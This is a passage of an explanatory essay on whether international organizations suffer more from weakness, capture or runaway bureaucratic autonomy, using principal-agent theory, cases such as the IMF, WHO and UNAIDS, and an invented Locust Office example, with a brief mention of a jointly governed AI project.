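# Whether international organizations suffer more from weakness than from runaway autonomy

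## Delegation, control and three ways an international organization can fail

An international organization is a body that states set up by agreement, with member states and a permanent staff. Examples are the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble. Two groups run such a body. Government delegates sit in its governing bodies, usually an assembly of all members and often a smaller board that supervises the work between assemblies. The secretariat, made up of the permanent staff and its executive head, works under them. The relative size of the two groups varies a great deal. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), a small headquarters staff mainly supports negotiations between governments. The United Nations Children's Fund has about 14,000 staff, 84 per cent of whom work in country and regional offices, according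 to Lall's *Making International Institutions Work* (2023).

*Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) describes incompatible complaints about international organizations. Protesters at the WTO's 1999 meeting in Seattle saw runaway bureaucracies of economists. Other critics saw a front behind which powerful Western countries impose their will. Critics of United Nations peacekeeping in Bosnia and Rwanda blamed governments for withholding the authority and capacity that peacekeepers needed. These complaints correspond to three failures that political scientists debate: runaway autonomy, capture and weakness. Anyone designing a new organization needs to know which is the larger danger, because the remedies conflict. Tightening members' control to restrain officials may leave the organization unable to work or let its strongest member dominate it.

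### Why governments delegate

Hawkins and colleagues define delegation as a conditional grant of authority from a principal to an agent. The agent carries out the delegated task, and the principal must be able to take the authority back. In an international organization, the member states are the principal and the organization is the agent, though in daily practice the secretariat acts for it. Companies, campaigners and journalists may influence both sides, but they are not principals because they can neither grant the authority nor revoke it. By the same test, a single powerful member is seldom the principal on its own, because the members grant and revoke authority together, under whatever voting rule they have adopted.

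Governments can cooperate without a standing body, by treaty or through ad hoc meetings. *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations* (Abbott and Snidal, 1998) identifies two properties that make a standing body worth having: centralization and independence. Suppose thirty governments set up a Locust Office (an invented body) to find swarms early and spray them before they cross borders. Centralization means the governments share one fleet of survey planes and one set of maps instead of each keeping its own. Independence means that a government will let the Office photograph its farmland when it would never let a neighbour's air force do so. Members therefore value the Office partly for its independence, but that independence also worries them.

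Hawkins and colleagues argue that member states are less likely to delegate the further apart their preferences are and the less the voting rules match the distribution of power. Awad and Riquelme (2024) reach a related result in a formal model in which states send each other costly signals about what they want. In the model, states delegate only if their aims are close enough and they are fairly sure of each other's preferences.

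### The principal-agent model, step by step

The members first delegate a task with some discretion. Discretion is the part of the contract in which the principal sets the goal and leaves the method open. The Locust Office's charter might tell it to keep swarms below a certain size, or it might specify which planes fly which routes on which days. The second version leaves the office less room to abuse its power, but also less room to adapt when locusts do something unexpected.

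Next, the aims of officials and member states diverge. Economists who use the model tend to assume that officials want bigger budgets and more authority. Cortell and Peterson, in *Synthesizing Rationalist and Constructivist Approaches to International Organizations*, instead trace the divergence to professional training. Doctors at the WHO may come to see themselves as trustees of the world's health, and WTO judges as caretakers of the trade treaty, and either role will sometimes put them at odds with the governments that employ them. But staff who feel dependent on member states for their jobs and resources will stay closer to what those states want, and officials on loan from national governments are less likely to share a common outlook.

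Diverging aims do harm mainly because members cannot see everything. In the model, this problem takes two forms: hidden information, where the agent knows things that the principal does not, and hidden action, where the principal cannot observe what the agent does. How bad the problem gets depends on the task. Lall rates three common tasks as easy for governments to monitor: hosting negotiations, reporting on compliance with agreements, and giving technical assistance that the recipient government helps to carry out. He rates three others as hard to monitor: designing policy conditions for a country, allocating loans, and running operations in the field. The member-state boards of the IMF and the World Bank have repeatedly drawn criticism for rubber-stamping staff proposals, which is roughly what one would expect where the staff know the borrower and the delegates do not.

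Members therefore use several kinds of control. They can write a narrow *mandate*, in which Cortell and Peterson consider the most important clause to be the one on whether staff may use their powers without asking members first. They can *monitor* the organization through reporting duties, an outside evaluator or a new oversight committee. They can use the *budget*, as when member states froze the WHO's regular budget and major donors cut their funding after a critical inspection report in 1993. They can use *appointments*, as when several American administrations blocked the appointment of judges to the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears trade disputes on appeal. They can *sanction* officials by cutting posts or taking back powers. They can also *exit*. The United States stopped paying its dues to UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, after it admitted Palestine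 in 2011, and formally left in 2019. Heldt, Mello and colleagues (2022) describe these cases in *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?* They treat them as reactions to unwanted behaviour but concede that governments also cut budgets and staff for unrelated reasons.

Members' tools for controlling international organizations do not work equally well everywhere. *Regaining control of errant agents?* compares the European Commission during the eurozone crisis with the WHO in the 1990s. It attributes members' success in regaining control to the type of monitoring, how fragmented the organization is, and whether the threatened sanctions are credible.

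The voting rule also matters, because the thirty members may disagree. If reining in the Locust Office requires consensus, one government that likes what the Office is doing can protect it from the other twenty-nine. But consensus also lets any one government veto a staff proposal to do something new.

Finally, the members weigh it all up. Hawkins and colleagues count as agency losses both the damage from unwanted action and the cost of writing contracts and supervising, and note that some loss arises even with a perfectly sincere agent. They state the comparison in words, but it is easy to put in symbols. Let *B* be the benefit that members get from the organization's work, *S* the loss from unwanted action, and *C* the cost of control. Delegating is worthwhile when

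*B* > *S* + *C*.

In the standard account, more control lowers *S* and raises *C*, so sensible members stop adding control when the next unit would raise *C* by more than it lowers *S*, and they accept some misbehaviour. But control can also lower *B*, which is easy to miss in the inequality. If the Locust Office must wait three weeks for permission to fly, *S* may be close to zero, but the crops will be gone. Much of the dispute between those who fear runaway officials and those who fear weak organizations is about how strongly *B* depends on *C*.

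### Slack and autonomy

Agency slack occurs when an agent acts independently in ways its principal does not want. The agent may shirk, by putting in too little effort, or engage in slippage, by steering policy from the principal's preferred outcome towards its own. Heldt and colleagues cite the WHO's handling of pandemics, where critics alleged shirking, and the Appellate Body as a case of slippage, since American officials accused its judges of inventing obligations that no member had agreed to.

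That second example shows how hard the definition is to apply when there are many principals. Heldt and colleagues note another interpretation in a footnote, that the Trump administration may have wanted different things from its predecessors and set out to gridlock the WTO. The UNESCO case has the same difficulty. Washington saw slippage, while Russia and the African and Arab states had supported Palestine's admission. One member can see an act as slack while most of the others see it as faithful service. The definition of runaway autonomy below therefore depends on what the members *together* can stop, and the anger of one government, even the largest, does not establish it.

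Hawkins and colleagues define autonomy as the range of independent action still open to an agent once the principal's controls are in place. Officials can use their autonomy for the members' benefit, but when they use it against the members, that is slack. Autonomy also differs from discretion. United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion over which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but little autonomy, because the United States and other members of the Security Council constantly pressed them for particular results.

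Lall uses a narrower concept, *policy autonomy*, which is officials' ability to decide which problems within the mandate to address, and how, without interference from states. He looks for it in the staff's power to set the agenda, their ability to avoid a veto by any one government, and their access to money that does not come from governments. He also distinguishes the formal autonomy granted by the rules from the actual autonomy officials have.

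An organization's formal autonomy can differ widely from how its staff behave. *Means of Bureaucratic Influence* (2024) scores nine secretariats on eight formal features, including the share of staff with permanent contracts, the power to draft the agenda and the source of income, and compares the scores with 124 interviews about how staff behave. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, scored low on formal autonomy, and one official said it depended on about twenty funding countries. Yet its staff described taking positions that clashed with key donors. The International Labour Organization and UNESCO had strong formal autonomy, but their staff mostly waited for requests. Only the IMF clearly combined high formal autonomy with officials who push their own line. As the paper acknowledges, nine organizations are not a representative sample, and the interviews record how staff see themselves rather than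 what they achieve. Still, the findings show that an organization's behaviour cannot be inferred from its charter alone.

### Where the money comes from

Funding matters in this dispute because it can be used to control an organization and because an organization may have too little of it. *Assessed contributions* are dues that each member is legally obliged to pay, set by a formula. *Voluntary contributions* are whatever a government or other donor chooses to give on top. *Earmarked funding* is voluntary money that the donor ties to a particular purpose, project or country. Some organizations also earn income from fees, investments or interest on loans.

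*Means of Bureaucratic Influence* scores sources of income by the independence they give, with self-earned income highest, mandatory dues in the middle and voluntary gifts lowest. Members owe dues whether or not they liked last year's decisions, though some withhold them, while a donor can decline to repeat a gift. Two organizations with equal budgets can therefore differ in how independent they are. If nine-tenths of the Locust Office's income is earmarked for three countries, it may report a large income and still have nothing to spend when a swarm forms in a fourth.

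### Three failures

*Runaway autonomy* occurs when officials pursue their own aims and the member states, even acting together, cannot stop them. Suppose the Locust Office's director decides that pesticides do more harm than locusts and reassigns the fleet to monitoring farmers' chemical use. The members vote to end this, but the director continues, now funding the planes by selling the Office's maps to insurers.

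An organization fails through *weakness* when it lacks the money, authority, information or compliance it needs to do its job. Here the director wants only to kill locusts, but half the members pay late, two refuse to let the planes fly over their territory, and one hides a swarm for a month to protect its grain exports, so the planes are still on the ground when the swarm crosses the border.

*Capture* occurs when one or a few members use an organization for their own ends, against its stated purpose. For example, the richest member of a crop-spraying organization might pay two-fifths of the budget and put one of its nationals in charge of flight planning. The planes then fly on time and with full tanks, but they spray the regions that supply that member's food companies and leave the poorest members' fields untreated.

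An international organization can fail because of who controls it or because it lacks the means to act. In runaway autonomy, officials have too much control, and in capture, a few governments do. Weakness is a lack of means, and it can occur whether officials or a few governments are in control. The three failures therefore don't fit on a single scale from too much freedom to too little, with a healthy balance somewhere in between.

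Tight control is therefore compatible with good work. Even if its members must approve every flight plan, the Locust Office can kill the swarms as long as they approve within a day and pay their dues. Likewise, a body whose main job is to host negotiations loses little from close supervision, since the delegates are already present. Underfunding does not guarantee obedience, and it can even cause slippage. If its members leave the Office short of cash, it may take a contract from a pesticide manufacturer and start recommending the manufacturer's product. One failure can also lead to another. A member that wants to capture an organization may find it easiest to keep the general budget low and offer earmarked money to fill the gap.

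### What "suffers more" can mean

The claim that international organizations suffer more from weakness than from runaway autonomy may mean that weakness is more common or that it does more harm, and one can be true without the other. Imagine that over twenty years, thirty of a hundred organizations turn out too weak to do their jobs and two escape their members' control. Weakness is then fifteen times as common, and if every failure does equal damage, it also does far more harm in total. But if a single runaway does as much damage as twenty weak organizations, runaways do more harm in total, by 40 units to 30. The break-even point is a runaway fifteen times as harmful as a weak organization. People who agree on every count of past cases can still disagree about whether a particular new organization would do more than fifteen times as much harm by escaping control as by being weak.

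Counts of past cases also need careful handling, for reasons that follow from the model. If Awad and Riquelme are right, the governments that distrusted each other most never founded an organization, so the organizations available for study tend to be the safer ones. Runaways may also be rare because the controls work, in which case it would be a mistake to loosen the controls because runaways are rare. Finally, unpaid dues appear in published accounts, while slack depends on hidden information and hidden action, so it is hard for researchers to count and for governments to police.

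A *prior* is the probability assigned to an outcome before examining the particular case, usually based on similar past cases. In the invented hundred, the prior for weakness is 30 per cent and for runaway autonomy 2 per cent, or odds of fifteen to one. Details of the case then change the odds. If the new body will do work that its members cannot check, and that feature is five times as common among past runaways as among past weak bodies, the odds fall to three to one. Weakness is still more likely, but by a much smaller margin. The answer depends heavily on which past cases count as similar, and that choice is open to argument when an organization's task is unprecedented.

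In a joint AI project, the governments of several countries would sponsor and oversee the development of advanced AI. In the principal-agent model, those governments would be the principal and the project's staff would be the agent. The record of older international organizations is therefore one place to look for a prior, even though proposals for such a project differ.

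## The case that runaway autonomy is the main danger

People who fear runaway autonomy most see older international organizations as bodies that kept growing after their founders stopped paying attention. Governments set up an office for a limited purpose. Its staff find related problems to work on and ask for more money, and thirty years later the founders are paying for an institution they did not plan and cannot easily shrink. On this view, weakness is the lesser worry because members can fix it whenever they like by voting more money or wider powers. Autonomy is harder to undo because a larger staff has more influence to resist cuts.

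### From the voter to the international official

The economist Roland Vaubel has made a similar argument since the 1980s. *Staff growth in international organizations* (Vaubel, Dreher and Soylu, 2007) tests the argument statistically, and its 2003 working-paper version gives the reasoning behind it.

The argument begins with voters, who choose a government that, together with others, instructs an international organization. Both steps are principal-agent relationships in which the agent departs in some way from the principal's wishes, and international officials are two steps removed from the public that pays their salaries. The working paper sums this up: "There is no delegation without misrepresentation."

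Growth in membership weakens each government's incentive to monitor, even if no government becomes lazier. Suppose the Locust Office wastes 3 million dollars a year, and an audit that would end the waste costs 200,000 dollars. If thirty members pay equal shares, each would save only 100,000 dollars, so no government will commission the audit on its own. With ten members, each would save 300,000 dollars and any of them might do it. Growth also makes it harder to persuade the other members to act, and to find out what is going on in a bigger, more distant and more multilingual office. A member that pays a quarter of the budget would still find the audit worthwhile, so in Vaubel's argument supervision depends heavily on the largest contributor.

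Officials have steady reasons to want more staff and a bigger budget, which bring power, prestige and comfort. The working paper draws on C. Northcote Parkinson's claim in the 1950s that bureaucracies expand even when their tasks shrink. One way this can happen is through a ratchet. If a year of high demand adds ten posts and a year of low demand removes only four, the office has sixty more posts after ten years of each, even with no long-term rise in demand.

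Vaubel and his co-authors support this account with earlier findings, several of them Vaubel's own. The size of the IMF's staff did not depend on the severity of its members' payments problems, and the size of the World Bank's staff did not depend on the number of new credits. Lending by the Bank's arm for the poorest countries sped up shortly before donors were due to refill its funds. After-tax salaries at the organizations studied were at least 50 per cent higher than those of comparable national officials, though part of that gap may compensate people for working abroad. The salary studies date from 1985 and 1991.

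### Counting the staff

Vaubel and his co-authors used staff numbers for the test because they are easier to measure than waste or influence. They collected 817 annual observations from 27 organizations between 1950 and 2001 and estimated the elasticity of staff with respect to membership, meaning the percentage by which staff grows when membership grows by one per cent. Countries that join late tend to be small, so without a bureaucratic problem staff should grow no faster than membership, and probably more slowly. An elasticity above one therefore suggests such a problem.

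On average, staff grew by 3.2 per cent a year and the number of members by 2.5 per cent:

3.2 / 2.5 = 1.28.

A regression that allowed for fixed differences between organizations, and for some changes in their tasks, gave an elasticity of 1.36, which means that an organization that doubles its membership ends up with about 2.6 times the staff. The working paper acknowledges that some of the growth beyond doubling could have an innocent explanation. Larger offices may need more people just to keep one another informed. Among *n* officials there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who may need to coordinate, so ten officials make 45 pairs and twenty make 190.

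The elasticity of 1.36 is less solid than it looks, because staff and membership both rose for most of the half-century, and two series that rise together will appear connected even if neither drives the other. When the researchers controlled for a common time trend, the elasticity fell to 1.02, which they could not distinguish from one. When they controlled for the previous years' staff, the long-run elasticity fell to 0.82. The published article includes both the 1.36 figure and this caveat.

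The analysis also does little to account for the organizations' tasks. It includes a measure of output or a marker for new duties for only eight of the 24 organizations in the main sample. The UN refugee agency's staff grew fastest, at 6.9 per cent a year between 1986 and 2000, but the model does not include the number of refugees.

The figures after 1985 are evidence that members can stop the growth in staff. Average staff growth fell from 4.6 per cent a year before 1985 to 1.2 per cent afterwards. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization had 6,951 staff in 1985 and 4,072 in 1999, slightly fewer than in 1963, although its membership had risen from 106 to 175. The trend at UNESCO was nearly the same. Vaubel and his co-authors attribute most of the slowdown to American pressure. The United States cut its contributions to several bodies and left UNESCO for a time, and a new president of the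 World Bank pushed through large staff cuts in 1987.

Among the 17 organizations with data on contributions, they also found that a larger American share of the budget was associated with a smaller staff when a Republican was president. This result held after controlling for a steady time trend, but not after controlling for each year separately. It fits Vaubel's account of who has a reason to monitor. It also means that slack grew where the largest contributor was inattentive and shrank when it took an interest, which falls short of runaway autonomy.

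### Authority that does not come from member states

In Vaubel's account, officials want bigger budgets, so members can influence them by controlling the budget. Barnett and Finnemore, in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), describe a kind of power that budget cuts do not remove. Following the sociologist Max Weber, they argue that people defer to bureaucracies because bureaucracies apply impersonal rules and have expert knowledge. An international organization can use that deference to decide what counts as "development" or who counts as a "refugee", and governments then act within those categories. An organization can therefore be autonomous even when it is short of money. The same attachment to rules can make officials follow procedure at the expense of the mission, a failure Barnett and Finnemore call a pathology. They object to principal-agent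 models because a researcher has to assume in advance what officials want, whereas they argue that the organization's own culture shapes those wants. They draw on detailed case studies, including work on the World Bank, UN peacekeeping and the refugee agency. These studies show that officials have agendas of their own, but they do not measure how often those agendas prevail over the members' wishes.

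### Officials who help design new organizations

If officials have aims of their own, the best time to pursue them may be before an organization exists. Tana Johnson makes this case in *The Making of Global Governance*, the opening chapter of her book *Organizational Progeny* (2014). In a random sample of 180 intergovernmental organizations, officials from existing organizations took part in designing 65 per cent. Before 1945, only governments designed them. Officials took part in designing about 40 per cent of those founded between 1945 and 1949, and a majority of those founded in every decade since.

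Johnson argues that these officials use their role in the negotiations to *insulate* the new body by weakening the mechanisms states can use to steer, monitor or reverse what it does. Insulation can include income from sources other than governments, board members who do not work for governments, infrequent oversight meetings, or voting rules that deny any single state a veto. Insulation set up for one task also protects the organization's other activities.

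One of Johnson's examples is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. Officials at the UN Environment Programme proposed such a body in 1985. The United States opposed it at first, but by 1987 the Reagan administration had changed its mind and drafted the plan. Part of the Panel's money comes through two UN bodies, which weakens the American threat to withhold funds. In 2002 the administration of George W. Bush wanted a less troublesome chair and campaigned abroad for an Indian economist against the American incumbent. The economist won and promptly criticized American environmental policy.

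The founding of UNAIDS, the joint UN programme on HIV/AIDS, is a more surprising case, because governments gave the design work to officials who had openly fought them. Johnson and Johannes Urpelainen examine it in *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (2012). By the early 1990s, the WHO, the World Bank, the UN Development Programme and three other bodies were each running an AIDS programme and raising money for it. The WHO alone collected 37 million dollars in one year on top of its regular budget. In 1993 the wealthy donor countries declared that one new organization should take over. The six bureaucracies condemned the idea and vowed to thwart it, but the donors then asked officials from those same six to design the replacement.

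Standard theory predicts the opposite, since members should give less discretion to agents who disagree with them. Johnson and Urpelainen explain the choice with a two-stage model in which governments first decide whether to delegate the design, and then how much discretion to allow. Officials who have run such organizations know things about design that governments do not, but applying that knowledge takes effort, which they can withhold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a body designed by governments alone would be worth 50 to them, and one designed with the officials' full effort would be worth 80, less 15 for features that the governments dislike. Governments would prefer the second, at 65. But the effort is a burden of 10 to the officials, so they will make it only if they can gain more than 10 by shaping the design. Governments therefore allow discretion so that officials will use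 their knowledge.

In UNAIDS, officials used their discretion to give the six parent organizations permanent places on the governing board. They also broke a long-standing UN norm by reserving five seats for civil society groups.

The case partly supports the fear of runaway autonomy, since officials left a lasting mark on an organization they had not wanted. But the donors still got their new body over the objections of six bureaucracies, and they chose to accept the officials' influence in exchange for expertise. The 65 per cent figure also needs careful reading, because "participation" ranges from providing a secretariat for the talks to writing the plan. Johnson and Urpelainen also find that the organizations governments founded without such help tend to be political forums, which need little expertise. That suggests officials take part most where governments need them most, so their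 involvement is not by itself a sign that governments have lost control.

### Compromises among rival governments

Governments can also weaken their own control without any help from officials. In *Unintended Agency Problems*, Bradford, Gadinis and Linos (2018) distinguish horizontal conflict, among member states over who gets what, from vertical conflict, between the members as a group and the organization's staff or courts. Horizontal conflict dominates at the founding, and governments protect themselves from each other. Bradford and colleagues argue that these protections later make the organization harder to control.

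Four kinds of protection do most of the damage:

- States demand unanimity so that rivals cannot outvote them, and the same veto later shields the staff.
- States insist on posts for their own nationals. People from many countries then work side by side for years and develop loyalties to the organization.
- States place the headquarters in a small neutral country, far from any rival's capital, and so far from their own.
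- States each add a favourite issue to the agenda. The mandate becomes so broad that officials have to choose priorities, and the choice gives them power.

A unanimity rule can make it hard to reverse an organization's unauthorized action even when nearly all members dislike it. If each of thirty members independently has only a 5 per cent chance of liking the action, the chance that all thirty agree to reverse it is 0.95 to the power of 30, or about 21 per cent. Under majority rule, reversal would be nearly certain.

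Bradford and colleagues' main example is the European Union. Governments made the European Commission and the European Court of Justice independent so that no member could use them against the others. The Court then developed broad rights of free movement from sparse treaty language, often in cases the Commission brought against governments. Decades later, anger at free movement helped persuade British voters to leave the EU.

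But this history can be read in two ways. Governments have amended the European treaties several times since those rulings without removing the rights. Either most of them came to approve of the rights, or they disapproved but could not get the unanimous agreement needed to remove them. Both would look the same from outside, though the first would be loyal service and the second runaway autonomy.

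Rivalry among members does not always favour officials, either. In Vaubel's data, organizations whose members differ more in income have smaller staffs, which fits the argument of Hawkins and colleagues that divided governments delegate less to begin with. Bradford and colleagues count the development bank founded by Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa as a symptom of the same problem, but those countries were mainly complaining about capture, because they thought Europeans and Americans held too much power in the IMF.

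### Getting control back

How much runaway autonomy should worry a founder depends partly on whether members can regain control. *Regaining control of errant agents?* compares the WHO and the European Commission and suggests that members can, most easily when monitoring is central, the organization is not fragmented and the threat of a budget cut is credible. The trouble at the WHO came in the same years as the donors' anger about the competing AIDS programmes. The Commission's case comes from 2015, when it was handling rescue lending for eurozone governments that disagreed over the terms.

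Each condition addresses a difficulty that Vaubel describes or implies. Central monitoring makes one body responsible for supervision, so that thirty governments do not each leave it to the others. Officials find it harder to evade instructions in an organization with few separate power centres. If the Locust Office's regional branches raised their own money, a reprimand to headquarters would change little in the field. A threat to the budget gives a reprimand force, provided officials believe the members will carry it out.

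The WHO's members did freeze its regular budget, and its staff fell from 4,477 in 1985 to 4,000 by 1999. The WHO had misbehaved, but members who could do this had not lost control of it. They regained influence, however, by leaving the WHO with less money to do its job, and any growth then had to come from voluntary contributions.

### Mission creep or mission push

The IMF is the most disputed case of *mission creep*, the gradual shift of an organization's activities away from its original mandate. Its founding articles of 1944 did not provide for attaching policy conditions to loans. *Mission Creep, Mission Push and Discretion in Sociological Perspective* (Babb and Buira 2004) traces how the IMF came to attach them anyway. Members amended the articles to authorize conditions only in 1969, more than a decade after the practice had begun. Peru's first loan arrangement, in 1954, was two pages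 long and set no explicit targets. Its 1993 arrangement was thirteen pages long and covered privatization, trade and the deregulation of labour law. The average number of binding structural conditions per programme, meaning conditions on a country's laws and institutions, rose from 2 in 1987 to 16 in 1997. During the Asian financial crisis, Indonesia's programme reached 140 conditions, counting looser policy commitments.

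Vaubel's side sees this as staff going beyond their instructions. But Babb and Buira divide the expansion into three phases and attribute the latest mainly to the US Treasury. In the 1950s, staff turned lending into a standard routine with fiscal and monetary targets. In the 1970s, the Fund lost borrowers to private banks and had to soften some of its terms to attract customers, but it also began to require governments to keep up payments to those banks. Since the 1980s, it has demanded lasting changes to national economies, a phase Babb and Buira call "mission push".

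Some of their evidence comes from inside the Fund. Joseph Gold, who had long run its legal department, denied that its purposes gave it jurisdiction over economic growth. Jacques Polak, who had devised its original approach to lending, opposed adding the free movement of capital to its mission, a goal that member governments' ministerial committee had endorsed in 1997. If staff ambition caused mission creep, one would not expect veteran staff to resist it while ministers approved.

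The reply is strong for the third phase but weak for the first two, which Babb and Buira attribute to bureaucratic routine and to an alliance with private creditors. Even in the third phase, loans came to depend more on the judgement of management and staff and less on rules fixed at the outset, so officials gained power from a change the Treasury wanted. Buira was also not a neutral observer of American influence, because he worked for the secretariat of the G24, which coordinates developing countries' positions towards the Fund.

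The United States has since become the one complaining of mission creep. In 2023 Jay Shambaugh, a senior Treasury official in the Biden administration, urged the IMF to concentrate on macroeconomics and leave climate expertise to others. In April 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that work on climate, gender and social policy was crowding out the IMF's core tasks, and that "we must make the IMF the IMF again". The World Bank is open to the same criticism because it has built climate and gender goals into its operations.

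*The Scope Expansion of International Organizations* (Liu 2026) quotes both officials and offers the best available data on who drives such expansion. Liu collected 630,500 job postings from 234 organizations between 2007 and 2024, reasoning that job postings show what an organization does more reliably than its charter does. The paper follows two issues that rose quickly, climate change around the Paris agreement and artificial intelligence after the release of ChatGPT, and compares organizations whose most powerful member made the issue a priority with those whose most powerful member did not. Only the first group expanded into the new area. In interviews, 14 people with experience at 11 organizations said senior officials usually took the initiative, guessing what the powerful member would want before it gave any order.

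That finding partly supports both sides. Officials do start the expansion, often without authorization, and they sometimes misjudge how far they may go. One interviewee recalled that the IMF's leadership had wanted to work on vaccines and met American resistance. But officials expand in line with the powerful member's wishes and retreat when those wishes change. Job postings show what organizations hire for rather than what they achieve. An official who anticipates Washington's preferences may also still be ignoring those of most other members.

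The job postings Liu studied end before Bessent's speech, but they cover an earlier reversal of American policy. After Donald Trump won the 2016 election, organizations dominated by the United States reduced their focus on climate. If the pattern holds, the Fund and the Bank should have advertised fewer climate jobs since 2025. If they instead kept hiring for those jobs when their largest shareholder and the other members objected, that would be much better evidence of runaway autonomy than the American complaint.

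## The case that member states are the larger problem

Governments that can stop a secretariat from growing, or push the IMF into work that its veterans opposed, can also do an organization a lot of damage. Guzman (2012), in *Doctor Frankenstein's International Organizations*, describes damage that begins at the founding, when governments fear what they are about to create. Lall describes how governments damage an organization later by using it for purposes its founders did not intend.

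### The Frankenstein problem

Guzman, a law professor, argues that whenever governments set up an international organization, they risk losing control of it, as Victor Frankenstein loses control of his creature in Mary Shelley's novel. To be useful, the organization needs some power to act without asking every member first, and it can use that power against a government that granted it. Unlike Frankenstein, governments see the danger in advance and take many precautions. They may decide not to create the organization at all, or they can narrow its powers or give every member a veto, though Guzman warns that requiring consensus may remove much of the benefit of having an organization.

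Suppose every flight plan at the Locust Office needs the consent of all thirty members, and each member independently has a 3 per cent chance of objecting to it. The chance that a plan goes through is 0.97 to the power of 30, or about 40 per cent. If the Office would otherwise have produced benefits worth 100 and unwanted flights costing 10, the veto saves the members at most 10 and loses them about 60 in benefits.

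Guzman's monster differs somewhat from runaway autonomy because he looks at the organization from the position of one government at a time. His main example is South Africa, a founding member of the United Nations. In 1945 its government had good reason to think that its racial policies were safe from the Security Council. The Charter allowed binding measures only in response to a threat to peace or an act of aggression, and it barred the UN from intervening in domestic affairs. The United States, which had a veto, also practised racial discrimination. By the late 1980s neither the United States nor anyone else would protect South Africa from the Council. Guzman approves of the Council's part in ending apartheid, but argues that a government cannot predict how others will use a shared power thirty years later.

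But the Council's members still controlled it. They had changed their minds, and South Africa had no veto. A government that worries about this kind of monster fears being outvoted as well as fearing officials, so its precautions are partly against other governments. That fits the founding bargains Bradford and colleagues describe.

The simplest precaution governments can take is to give an organization a narrow mandate. They can describe a small task precisely and easily see when the organization strays from it, and a small organization that strays does less harm. Guzman thinks this helps explain why there are so many international organizations. By one count, there were 37 in 1909 and 378 in 1985.

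Some tasks need a broad mandate, however. A trade organization that limited only tariffs would achieve little, because a government could keep out the same goods with an import quota. When governments have to give an organization a broad mandate, Guzman expects them to restrict it in some other way. The WTO covers goods, services and intellectual property, but in practice its members decide unanimously, although its rules allow votes. The UN General Assembly can vote on almost any subject, but its resolutions are not binding.

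### What governments let organizations do

Guzman sorts the work of international organizations into four activities, and governments limit each in its own way.

*Action* means carrying out a defined task, as the WHO did when it ran the campaign that eradicated smallpox. Guzman considers this low-risk if governments specify the task well enough to keep the organization out of policymaking. His clearest example is the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, which keeps the world's measurements uniform. The World Bank is a harder case because the terms of its loans involve policy choices. He admits that governments can rarely specify a task this completely, and that many serious problems call for broader powers.

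Guzman rates action by international organizations as low-risk mainly because it seldom changes governments' legal obligations. It looks riskier when judged by what governments can observe, since Lall lists both lending and field operations among the tasks that are hard to monitor. A government may give up very little legal sovereignty to an organization that does this work and still not know what the organization's staff are doing.

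*Providing a forum* means hosting talks among governments. The WTO and its predecessor, the GATT, have together hosted eight successful rounds of trade negotiations. The danger to any one government is small because an agreement binds only those that accept it. Some governments still resist the creation of a forum or stay away from its meetings because it can expose them to political pressure.

*Speech* covers the rules and statements that an organization issues without the consent of every member. Governments rarely let organizations issue legally binding rules this way. Guzman finds only three settings in which an organization can bind a member against its will: the European Union, the Security Council, and a few bodies that set technical standards in narrow fields such as chemical weapons. The Council needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from its five permanent members, so the governments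 that designed it are protected from its power. Even its binding resolutions can fail. In 1998 it demanded that Belgrade stop attacking civilians in Kosovo and negotiate, but the atrocities of 1999 followed. Governments give organizations much more freedom to issue guidelines, declarations and other statements without legal force, which make up a large share of what international organizations produce.

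*Dispute resolution* means a formal procedure for judging between members. A ruling can go against a government that has not agreed to it, even at the WTO, which usually decides by unanimity. A government can limit this risk by withdrawing its consent to be judged. The United States did so in 2005, after the International Court of Justice had ruled against it in several cases about foreign prisoners' access to their consulates. The withdrawal protected it from future cases under the treaty involved but did not cancel the earlier rulings.

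Guzman suggests that governments "may even be taking too many precautions". He is right to hedge, because the rarity of binding powers that he describes could equally result from governments being sensibly careful.

The best support for Guzman's suggestion is that governments gave binding powers to the UN Security Council but nothing similar to a body for trade or human rights, even though sovereignty matters most to them in questions of war. Guzman considers two explanations, that the gains from peace are exceptionally large and that 1945 was an exceptional moment, and finds neither fully convincing. He notes that the net gain from binding powers might be larger in trade, where a government risks less by losing a vote. If so, governments have been missing out on gains for decades.

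But the Security Council is a poor guide to what governments will accept when they have a choice. The permanent members kept a veto, and Guzman himself says the others received a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Its founding is better evidence that powerful governments imposed a risk on weaker ones than that governments judged the risk worth taking.

### Why governments misuse their own creations

Vaubel, like Barnett and Finnemore, implies that organizations with more autonomy tend to do their jobs worse. In his 2017 article *Beyond Institutional Design*, Lall objects that earlier researchers had examined this claim only in single organizations. He accepts that officials have aims of their own, but argues that those aims do less harm than the aims of governments.

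An official who wants a larger budget has a reason to run the organization well, because governments and other donors are more likely to fund one that seems to work. An official who wants influence also needs a good reputation, since most international organizations rely on persuasion. Surveys and close studies of secretariats also suggest that many officials believe in their organization's purpose, either because believers apply for the jobs or because people come to believe in the purpose through the work.

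Governments, on the other hand, have reasons to change course once the organization exists. Economists call this *time inconsistency*: a plan that looks best in advance stops looking best when the time comes to carry it out. Before the Locust Office opens, all thirty members want it to send planes wherever the swarms are worst. Once the planes are flying, each member would like them over its own fields. Suppose each gets 10 a year from an honestly run Office, and a member that diverts planes gains 3 while costing each of the others 0.2. Diverting planes then pays for any one member, whatever the others do. But if all thirty do it, each ends up with

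10 + 3 − (29 × 0.2) = 7.2.

Economists who study monetary policy recommend letting an independent central bank set it, because the bank has no reason to abandon the original plan. By the same reasoning, an international organization with policy autonomy should serve its members as a group better, because its officials can resist individual governments.

This argument is weakest in its claim about officials, whose good incentives depend on donors being able to see how well the organization performs. Yet Lall also argues that an organization gains autonomy when outsiders find its work hard to understand or check. Both claims can hold if outsiders see the results but not the methods. For example, a government can learn whether food reached a famine without following every purchase and lorry. Where the results are also hard to see, officials face much less pressure to perform, and Vaubel's concerns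 apply again.

### Why the charter does not settle it

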